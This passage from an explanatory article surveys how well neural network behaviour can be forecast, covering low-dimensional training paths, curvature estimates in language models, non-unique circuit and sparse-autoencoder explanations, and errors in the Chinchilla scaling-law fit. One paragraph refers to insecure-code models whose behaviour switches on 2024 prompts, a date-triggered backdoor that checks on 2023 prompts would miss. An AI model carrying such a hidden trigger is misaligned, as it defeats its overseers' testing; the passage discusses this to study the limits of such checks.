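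Each model is then a point in a space with 450,000 dimensions, nine free probabilities for each of the 50,000 training images. Mao and colleagues looked for the axes that best preserved the distances between all pairs of models. They call the share preserved the "explained stress", which is similar to explained variance in statistics. They repeated the analysis with 792 models trained on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes.

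| Predictions compared | Top 3 dimensions | Top 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

Each successive dimension matters less, as in a hyperribbon. Nearly all the networks started close to the same point, where every class is equally likely, and those that trained well ended close to the correct labels. They mostly took similar routes in between, although very different ones were possible. Architecture affected the route most, followed by the optimisation method and batch size. A larger network took much the same route as a smaller one of the same type but moved further with each update.

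This coarse regularity is strong enough that a forecaster who knows a network's architecture and how far it has progressed can say a good deal about its predictions without looking at its weights. Mao and colleagues measured a model's progress along the line from uniform guessing to the correct labels, and this one number accounted for 88% of the variation in test error. When they computed the main axes from only 50 training images, the axes still preserved much of the distance between models.

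However, about 1,500 of the saved models strayed well away from the common path while making errors on 90% of images, no better than guessing. More than half of the networks that strayed like this later reached zero training error.

A more serious reservation is that the distance averages over images. If two networks differ on only 50 of the 50,000 images, those images get a thousandth of the total weight. Fifty dimensions that preserve 98% of the stress may therefore be enough to forecast typical predictions, but could still miss a rare and very important behaviour.

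### Why so few dimensions are enough

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) argues that the low dimension seen in trained networks comes from the task and its data. The smooth-curve argument in the previous section relied on a model's limited flexibility, which can't explain hyperribbons here because a large enough network can fit any labels, including random ones.

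They first trained linear models on the same images. These models can only take weighted sums of their inputs and fit the data less well, but their training paths resembled those of the deep networks. Axes computed from the linear models alone preserved the distances among all the models almost as well as axes computed from all of them, though somewhat less well when only the deep networks were considered. The resemblance matters because training a linear model is simple enough to analyse exactly.

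The analysis uses the input correlation matrix, K, which records how similar each training example is to every other. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the examples, and a large eigenvalue means that the pattern is strong. If the learning rate is α, each training step multiplies the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ by (1 − αλ). With α = 1 and three patterns of strength 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, the remaining errors are:

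| Pattern strength | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 61% |

At any moment, the model has finished learning some patterns, is partway through others, and has hardly started on the rest. If the patterns' strengths fall off quickly, only a few patterns are changing at a time. Mao and colleagues found such a fall-off in photographs, numerical representations of text and recordings of birds.

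The number of dimensions also depends on the size of the random starting weights and the length of training. When the starting weights are small compared with the weights that solve the task, all runs begin with nearly the same predictions and stay close together. Large starting weights scatter the runs. Longer training can also add dimensions, because the model learns the weaker patterns later and the scatter along them only then becomes visible. Mao and colleagues measured how many dimensions capture 95% of the variance under different combinations of these conditions. When the solution weights were at least about nine times as large as the starting weights, a continuous region of conditions needed fewer than three dimensions. With large starting weights and data whose patterns are of similar strength, the number was high however long training lasted.

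The theory therefore also predicts when the regularity should fail. Mao and colleagues point out such failures in their earlier experiments, where networks that started very far from the usual initial weights did not stay within a low-dimensional set. The proofs cover linear models and some closely related ones. For deep networks, the argument relies on the resemblance between the paths, which is suggestive but could have other causes.

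Bauer and colleagues provide separate evidence from a deep network. They shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained the same kind of network on the same images. It again reached perfect accuracy on the training set, but this time the number of moderate and large eigenvalues grew during training, at the expense of the very smallest, which is the opposite of what happened with the correct labels. Having far more weights than examples therefore does not produce the usual spectrum unless the labels are also related to the images.

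This agrees with the linear analysis, which assumes that a fixed rule produces the labels from the inputs, so that the labels depend mostly on the strongest patterns. Shuffled labels follow no such rule, so a network has to use weak patterns as well to fit them, and more combinations of its weights become important.

### Language models

The evidence so far comes from image classifiers, and there is much less for language models. Most of it concerns Pythia, a family of openly released models with saved copies from throughout training. It consists mainly of measurements around the weights of single models, and it doesn't show that language models with different designs follow a shared path through the space of predictions, as the image classifiers did.

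*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) gives the first estimate of the Hessian's eigenvalues for a language model with around 100 billion parameters, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The Hessian describes how the loss curves as the weights change. It equals the Fisher matrix when a model fits its data perfectly. Otherwise it can have negative eigenvalues, for directions in which the loss curves downwards. The OpenAI model had very large negative eigenvalues on a sample of Wikipedia text, so its weights were not at a minimum of the loss for that text. The estimate used only ten steps of an iterative method, and Granziol and Juarev call it "only indicative" because they don't know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

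Their results for smaller models are more informative. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, had a few isolated large eigenvalues, much like an image classifier. When the step size in the numerical calculation was too large or too small, these eigenvalues could not be distinguished from the rest.

Granziol and Juarev also tested the common shortcut of calculating each layer's curvature separately and ignoring interactions between layers. In Qwen-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, the error was 94% as large as the quantity they were trying to calculate. In a model trained further on computer code, it was above 100%. Sloppy models of cells are similar in that their stiff combinations mix many parameters. Someone simplifying a network therefore can't simplify each layer as if its effects were independent of the others.

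Counting the parameter combinations that matter requires a threshold, and the count may depend heavily on where the threshold is set. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) estimated the Fisher eigenvalues of all 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 points in training. The inputs were strings of nested brackets, which the model had to close in the right order. There was no gap between large and small eigenvalues. Across the smallest thresholds examined, lowering the threshold a hundredfold raised the count about fifteenfold.

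Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters, has a measure of effective dimension that doesn't need a threshold in principle. It measures how quickly the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss, ε, decreases. The volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where the exponent λ (not an eigenvalue here) is called the local learning coefficient. In the toy formula, the data fix the product of a and b at 6, so the acceptable pairs form a narrow band along a curve. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller makes the band ten times narrower, so λ = ½. If the data fixed both numbers, the acceptable pairs would form a small patch whose area would shrink a hundredfold, and λ would be 1. In general, a model with d parameters has λ = d/2 if the data determine all of them, and a lower λ if some are redundant.

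Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested estimates of this coefficient on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a limited set of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). Models with a higher effective dimension needed more precise weights, as the theory suggests.

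The agreement shows that the estimates measure something real, but not that their absolute values are right. Urdshals and colleagues say the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large language models. The standard method should sample weights close to the trained ones, but Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B it moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the sampling enough to keep the predictions intact, the result reflected the method's built-in assumptions instead of the model.

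Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model a little more for a particular task, gives a much smaller number. Urdshals and colleagues cite Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), who adapted RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, by adjusting only 200 numbers and achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. But this is the number of adjustments needed to redirect abilities the model already has, and it is unclear how it relates to the dimension of the whole model.

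### Flat on some inputs, steep on others

All these counts depend on the inputs that the researchers used, because the Fisher matrix is an average over inputs. Suppose a model predicts y = ax₁ + bx₂ and is tested only on cases where x₂ = 0. Changing b has no effect on any test result, so the b direction is perfectly flat, however many such cases are tested. On a new case with x₂ = 5, changing b by 2 changes the prediction by 10.

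Ji and colleagues state the general rule that changing how often inputs occur doesn't change the learning coefficient, as long as the same inputs remain possible and none becomes vanishingly rare. Adding or removing kinds of input can change it. A new kind of input is therefore riskier for a forecast than a shift in the mix of familiar ones, although such a shift can still change the size of the effects.

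In the 2023 image experiments of Mao and colleagues, models that differed on the training images tended to differ in a similar way on test images of the same kind. Ten axes computed from predictions on the training images preserved 52% of the distances between models on the test images, nearly as much as the 56% preserved by axes computed from the test images. Yet the test images also revealed large differences that had almost disappeared on the training images. Fully connected networks and large residual networks (which have shortcuts between layers) both had almost no training error, but their median test errors were 39.7% and 9.6%, respectively.

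Changing the kind of text had a larger effect in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues ranked the model's components by estimated learning coefficient and by how much disabling each one changed the predictions. The two rankings agreed fairly well on artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Measurements on one kind of bracket text are therefore a poor guide to another. The comparison can't show exactly what changed, because Ji and colleagues had worked out which components handle brackets only for the artificial strings.

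In the insecure-code models from the first section, any combination of weights that affected only the answers to 2024 prompts would look perfectly flat in a Fisher matrix measured on 2023 prompts. If a developer simplified such a model by discarding the flat combinations, the result could match every answer she had checked and still wrongly predict the original model's answers to 2024 prompts.

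## Enumeration and repetition studies: is a mechanistic explanation unique?

Besides discarding flat combinations of weights, researchers can simplify a network through mechanistic interpretability, which explains the network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher picks out part of the network, such as a circuit, and states what it computes. Two researchers who follow the same rules might pick out different parts, or disagree about what the same part computes.

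In very small networks, researchers can check whether an explanation is unique by listing every possible explanation and counting how many pass the standard tests. This is impossible for a whole language model, so they instead repeat the search with a different random seed, different examples or a different method, and see whether they get the same result.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

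In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use.

The first way starts with a circuit. The researcher removes everything outside the circuit, runs the rest as its own network, and compares its answers with the full network's. The circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. She then interprets each neuron in the circuit by labelling it as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we count only activity above 0.7. Either label is acceptable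 as long as the labels of later neurons fit with it.

The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR computes P = (A OR B) and Q = (A AND B), and answers 1 when P is 1 and Q is 0. Suppose we suspect that a certain neuron holds Q. On the input (1, 0), Q is 0 and the answer is 1. If we run the algorithm on (1, 0) again but give Q the value it has on (1, 1), the answer becomes 0. We make the same swap in the network by copying the neuron's activity from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0). If the neuron holds Q, the network's output should also change to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

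Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in this network, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two candidates and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each candidate. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places.

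The number of circuits somewhat overstates how much the explanations disagree. A perfect circuit may include a connection it doesn't need, and dropping that connection gives a second perfect circuit that nobody would call a rival explanation. But keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

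They repeated the exercise on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn many more tasks, so it is hard to say which trend would matter more for them.

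A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 128 neurons in each of its first two hidden layers. Méloux and colleagues couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they did enumerate the 3,209 in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

The XOR result should not worry a forecaster much. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and all the surviving explanations give the right answer for each. They can disagree only about what would happen if someone altered the network. The pragmatic stance from the first section, that an explanation need only predict well, is therefore easy to defend here. Méloux and colleagues also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make identical predictions.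 The pragmatic stance is harder to defend for a language model, because nobody can test it on every possible input.

For researchers who do want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal tests. These might require an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and to show that any component it leaves out has no effect. However, such tests rely on a formal definition, causal abstraction, which is all-or-nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes the definition hard to apply to partial or imperfect explanations, and explanations of language models are nearly always partial.

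### Aligning any algorithm with any network

A causal test also needs a rule for how a network may store a variable. In the XOR example, one neuron held Q, but in a larger network a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore first transform a layer's activity with an "alignment map" and look for the variable in the result. They train the map to make IIA as high as possible. They usually allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store information along directions in activity space, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

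Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that for any network that performs a task, and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two perfectly. They assumed that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that for any desired output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

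If a layer's activity still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's variable from it. The map can also turn a swapped value back into whatever activity produces the required answer. In that case the map is carrying out the algorithm, and the test provides no evidence about whether the network does.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on Pythia models, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested decides by the order of the names. With a flexible map, it reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover such models, so here the experiment goes further than the proof.

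The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, the learned maps did work on new sentences of the same kind. On a simpler task, though, one algorithm stayed at about 50% whichever map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that even their flexible map was too small for that algorithm.

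Linear maps were more discriminating, and in Pythia-410M they came close to a perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained. But nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A linear map will miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, which growing evidence suggests networks sometimes do, while a very flexible map can find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. An IIA of 100% therefore means little unless we know what kind of map produced it.

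### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Enumeration is possible in a language model if the search covers only a small group of neurons. When the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 random neurons left the answer unchanged. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz used three smaller models to investigate how many neurons such an effect needs.

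The questions had two steps, for example from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to its capital. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they showed on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (France) above the correct one (Paris). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that this effect rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

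In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model had a slight preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13). This is plausible because many different small changes can reverse a slight preference, but Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong after seeing some of the results. The search also considered only 12 neurons per question, so it would have missed any alternatives elsewhere in the model.

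Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks without holding any detectable information about the question. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the activity they had on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model depended on a constant signal from them, and someone who only zeroed them might have concluded that they stored facts about capitals.

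### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Many researchers hope that the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better units of explanation than neurons. If a model uses one set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activity should both find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and varying only the random seed.

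Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall match. They measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. In a layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In a layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Even across nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

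Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

The 30% figure counts every feature equally, however little it matters to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% because the study used a different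 model, smaller SAEs and a looser matching rule.

Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters, and were active less than half as often as stable ones. To allow for this lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction of the activity and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

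The unstable features differed from one SAE to the next but lay in much the same region of the space. The main directions that summarised the unstable features in one SAE summarised those in another almost as well. In a similar way, two people can describe any position on the same flat plane using different directions, one measuring distance north and east and the other northeast and southeast.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this mechanism could produce such instability using artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

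This clearly resembles the flask of two decaying substances, where the readings determined one combination of the rates well but neither rate on its own. In both cases, individual quantities change from fit to fit while something they jointly determine stays the same. But this is only an analogy, since stiff and sloppy combinations come from a Fisher matrix, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare directions and remove features. Each decay rate in the flask also has a large effect on the total, and only the errors in the two rates cancel, whereas unstable features have little effect even when deleted. The region these features occupy still has an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features.

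The low impact of unstable features is also an average over ordinary text, so one of these features could still be essential to a rare behaviour, as with the image classifiers.

A further control supports using repetition as a test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatically written feature descriptions could still score well, so a high-scoring description is not good evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

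### Designing an SAE that finds the same features twice

The stability of the features depends heavily on the choice of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older design had almost no unstable features, but it captured only 83% of the variation in the activity, compared with 89% for the standard modern design. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to improve both stability and accuracy. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, ignoring differences in order and sign, two training runs with unlimited data would produce almost the same features and assign almost the same activity to those features on every input.

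The second condition is necessary because two SAEs can have identical features and still use them differently. Suppose the features are north, east and northeast. A point one unit north and one unit east is the sum of "north" and "east", and also √2 times "northeast". Nelson and colleagues prove that some sets of features always allow this kind of ambiguity. They also prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable if it reconstructs the activity accurately, if features that could be confused point in nearly perpendicular directions, and if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

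They then made three changes to the standard design. The first lets features have negative activity, so that one feature can cover both a direction and its opposite. The second penalises overlapping directions among features that are likely to interact. The third computes which features are active over several steps. The table gives the overlap between two runs, which is the number of features active in both runs as a share of those active in either. Each column adds one change to the column before it.

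| Data | Standard SAE | Negative activity | Penalty for overlap | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, from random features | 11% | 49% | 49% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 40% | 63% | 53% | 38% |
| DINOv2 (an image model) | 52% | 52% | 59% | 36% |

The full design is almost perfect on artificial data, where the true features are known to exist. On real models, its two runs agree less about which features are active than two runs of the standard SAE do, slightly less on Pythia and much less on DINOv2. On Pythia, it does better than the standard SAE when measured by how much the features' activity differs in strength, but allowing negative activity does better still. Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle is that training doesn't reliably find the best solution. Giving the same result every time is only a minimum standard, since an SAE could repeat the same mistake.

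### Circuits made of components and circuits made of neurons

Researchers who look for circuits must choose how large the pieces should be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two sizes in five models with two to four billion parameters. The larger pieces were attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which each contain all the neurons in a layer. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 of these components. The smaller pieces were individual neurons, of which each model had at least 229,000.

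The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani identified the 10% of pieces that contributed most to the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the pieces identified in at least half of the examples. They measured reuse as the share of an example's identified pieces that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as how much more accuracy the model lost on a task when they switched off that task's circuit instead of another task's.

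They did all this with two automated methods, mainly edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) but also relevance patching. Both estimate how much the answer would change if a piece had the activity it has on a slightly altered prompt. The first two rows of the table are for EAP-IG, and relevance patching gave a similar contrast.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
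| Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Component-level circuits are consistent, but they reveal little about any particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. A circuit "for" Boolean logic therefore consists largely of parts that the model uses for all six tasks. Addition was an exception. Switching off the components that appeared in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on other tasks.

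Neuron-level circuits have the opposite problem. They are specific to a task, but the neurons that recur across examples are only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. A forecaster who knew the circuit would still not know most of the neurons involved in the next answer. SAE features didn't solve this in Gemma-2-2B, where feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and recurred only slightly more.

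The two methods also differed in which pieces they identified as important. Overlap is the number of pieces in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so identical circuits score 1. The two methods' component-level circuits for the same task scored only 0.23, while the circuits Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG for two different tasks scored 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

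### Different circuits with the same function

These overlap scores compare lists of parts, but two different lists might still describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the task fixed and varying only the words. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to supply the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four.

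To find a circuit, Makou and colleagues went through a model's connections one at a time and removed those that barely affected the output. They obtained 75 circuits by doing this with three sets of words in each of the five conditions, for five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 between circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 between circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

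Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those that appeared in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues also copied internal activity from a run on one sequence into a run on another. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two sequences came from the same band.

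To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models either to copy a symbol from the prompt or to recall an answer memorised in training, depending on the prompt's first symbol. In six models, they first confirmed, by switching off groups of components, that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

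The main result still comes from a favourable case, since copying a word requires the same operation whether the word is rare or common. A smaller replication, with models choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results, but both tasks are simple and all the pre-trained models belong to one family. Complete circuits also didn't always transfer well. In the largest model, circuits found on common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer ones, compared with 92% in the other direction. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

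Their experiments also suggest that methods can disagree because one of them works badly, which is another reason for caution about published circuits. In all but the smallest model, the pruning method's circuits reached at least 88% accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached at most 15%. This comparison may not apply to Li and Subramani's study, which used EAP-IG to select components and neurons instead of connections.

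A common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit when they test it, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore pass the test even though it leaves out most of the connections it needs.

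Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits. The search may be unstable, several small sets of connections may each be sufficient, or the model may contain independent pathways that do the same job. Their evidence supports the first two but doesn't settle the third. They recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which improved accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments.

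## Scaling-law fits: forecasting a model's loss

A developer planning a training run works from the final losses of smaller runs, because the network whose circuits and features she might study doesn't exist yet. The loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

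*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups scaling laws with simple empirical laws such as Boyle's, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume without tracking individual molecules. A scaling law similarly uses a model's size and the amount of its training data to predict its loss, with no need to track individual weights.

### The formula and the fit

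The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. If α is 1/3, multiplying the number of parameters by eight halves the second term.

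To estimate the five coefficients, the developer trains small models of various sizes on various amounts of data and looks for the values that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The usual measure of closeness squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result. To forecast a large model's loss, the developer then puts its planned N and D into the fitted formula.

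The formula can also be used to split a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The model size that gives the lowest loss for a budget C grows as Cᵃ, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and data should grow in the same proportion.

### The Chinchilla correction

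Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best trade-off between parameters and training tokens in three ways. They followed models of fixed size through training, compared models of different sizes at equal compute budgets, and fitted the formula. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio for Chinchilla (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens). The fitted formula gave a = 0.454, with a confidence interval only 0.001 wide, and implied far more tokens per parameter.

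In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to replicate the formula fit. Without a table of the losses, they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. They excluded five runs that used very little data for their model size and refitted the formula to the other 240. This gave a = 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and an 80% confidence interval about 0.05 wide. An interval as narrow as the one originally published would have required about 600,000 training runs.

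Borgeaud, one of Hoffmann's co-authors, later explained that the software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the search stop before it reached the best fit. It stopped early again when the team refitted the formula to resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. The coefficients barely moved from their starting values, so they looked extremely certain. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

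Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, ruled out imprecise reading of the chart as the explanation for the wide interval. Losses had previously been read from the colours of the dots, which is accurate only to about 0.01. Some charts in PDF files store the exact position of every dot, and Sun and Xiao's program used this to decode 115 runs from the chart of models at equal budgets. Their refit put *a* at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the finished one instead of from scratch. The correction widened the interval more than fortyfold, but it supported the original paper's main conclusion that model size and data should grow together.

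The comparison at equal budgets finds the best model size by fitting a parabola to the losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic errors to this fit, for example when the sizes tested are not centred on the best one.

### Similar losses from different coefficients

The table applies three sets of coefficients to Chinchilla's own size and data. The last row gives the optimal ratio that each set implies for the same training budget.

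| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, before rounding | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

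The replication's B is five times the original fit's, yet the two fits predict losses within 3% of each other. The replication's β is also larger, which more than offsets the larger B and makes the data term smaller, but its higher floor adds slightly more to the loss than the smaller data term removes. The recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ by up to fivefold. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original's printed coefficients give an optimum of 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, while the replication's give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

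The ratio is hard to determine because the loss barely depends on it near the optimum. According to the refitted formula, the model with 32 billion parameters would have reached a loss of 1.980, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla. Measured losses therefore give little information about exactly where the optimum lies, and a developer who followed the wrong recommendation would have ended up with only a slightly higher loss.

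The original coefficients came from a faulty fit, so the table doesn't show two equally good descriptions of the same runs. But the corrected fit has a milder form of the same weakness, with a standard error of 62% of the estimate for B and under 2% for E. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose sixfold to 12,530 and β rose to 0.45, but the forecast for Chinchilla moved only from 1.97 to 2.01, and the recommended ratio only to about 26 tokens per parameter. The runs determine the total loss of a model not too far from those in the fit, and they show that size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. They leave B very uncertain, and for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

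A difference of a few hundredths in loss matters, because under the refitted formula, lowering the loss from 1.974 to 1.937 would take about four and a half times as much computing power. The gap between the forecasts also grows as they extrapolate further. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the printed coefficients give a loss of 1.80 and the refitted ones give 1.88, a gap twice as large as the one at Chinchilla's size.

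### How the coefficients compensate for one another

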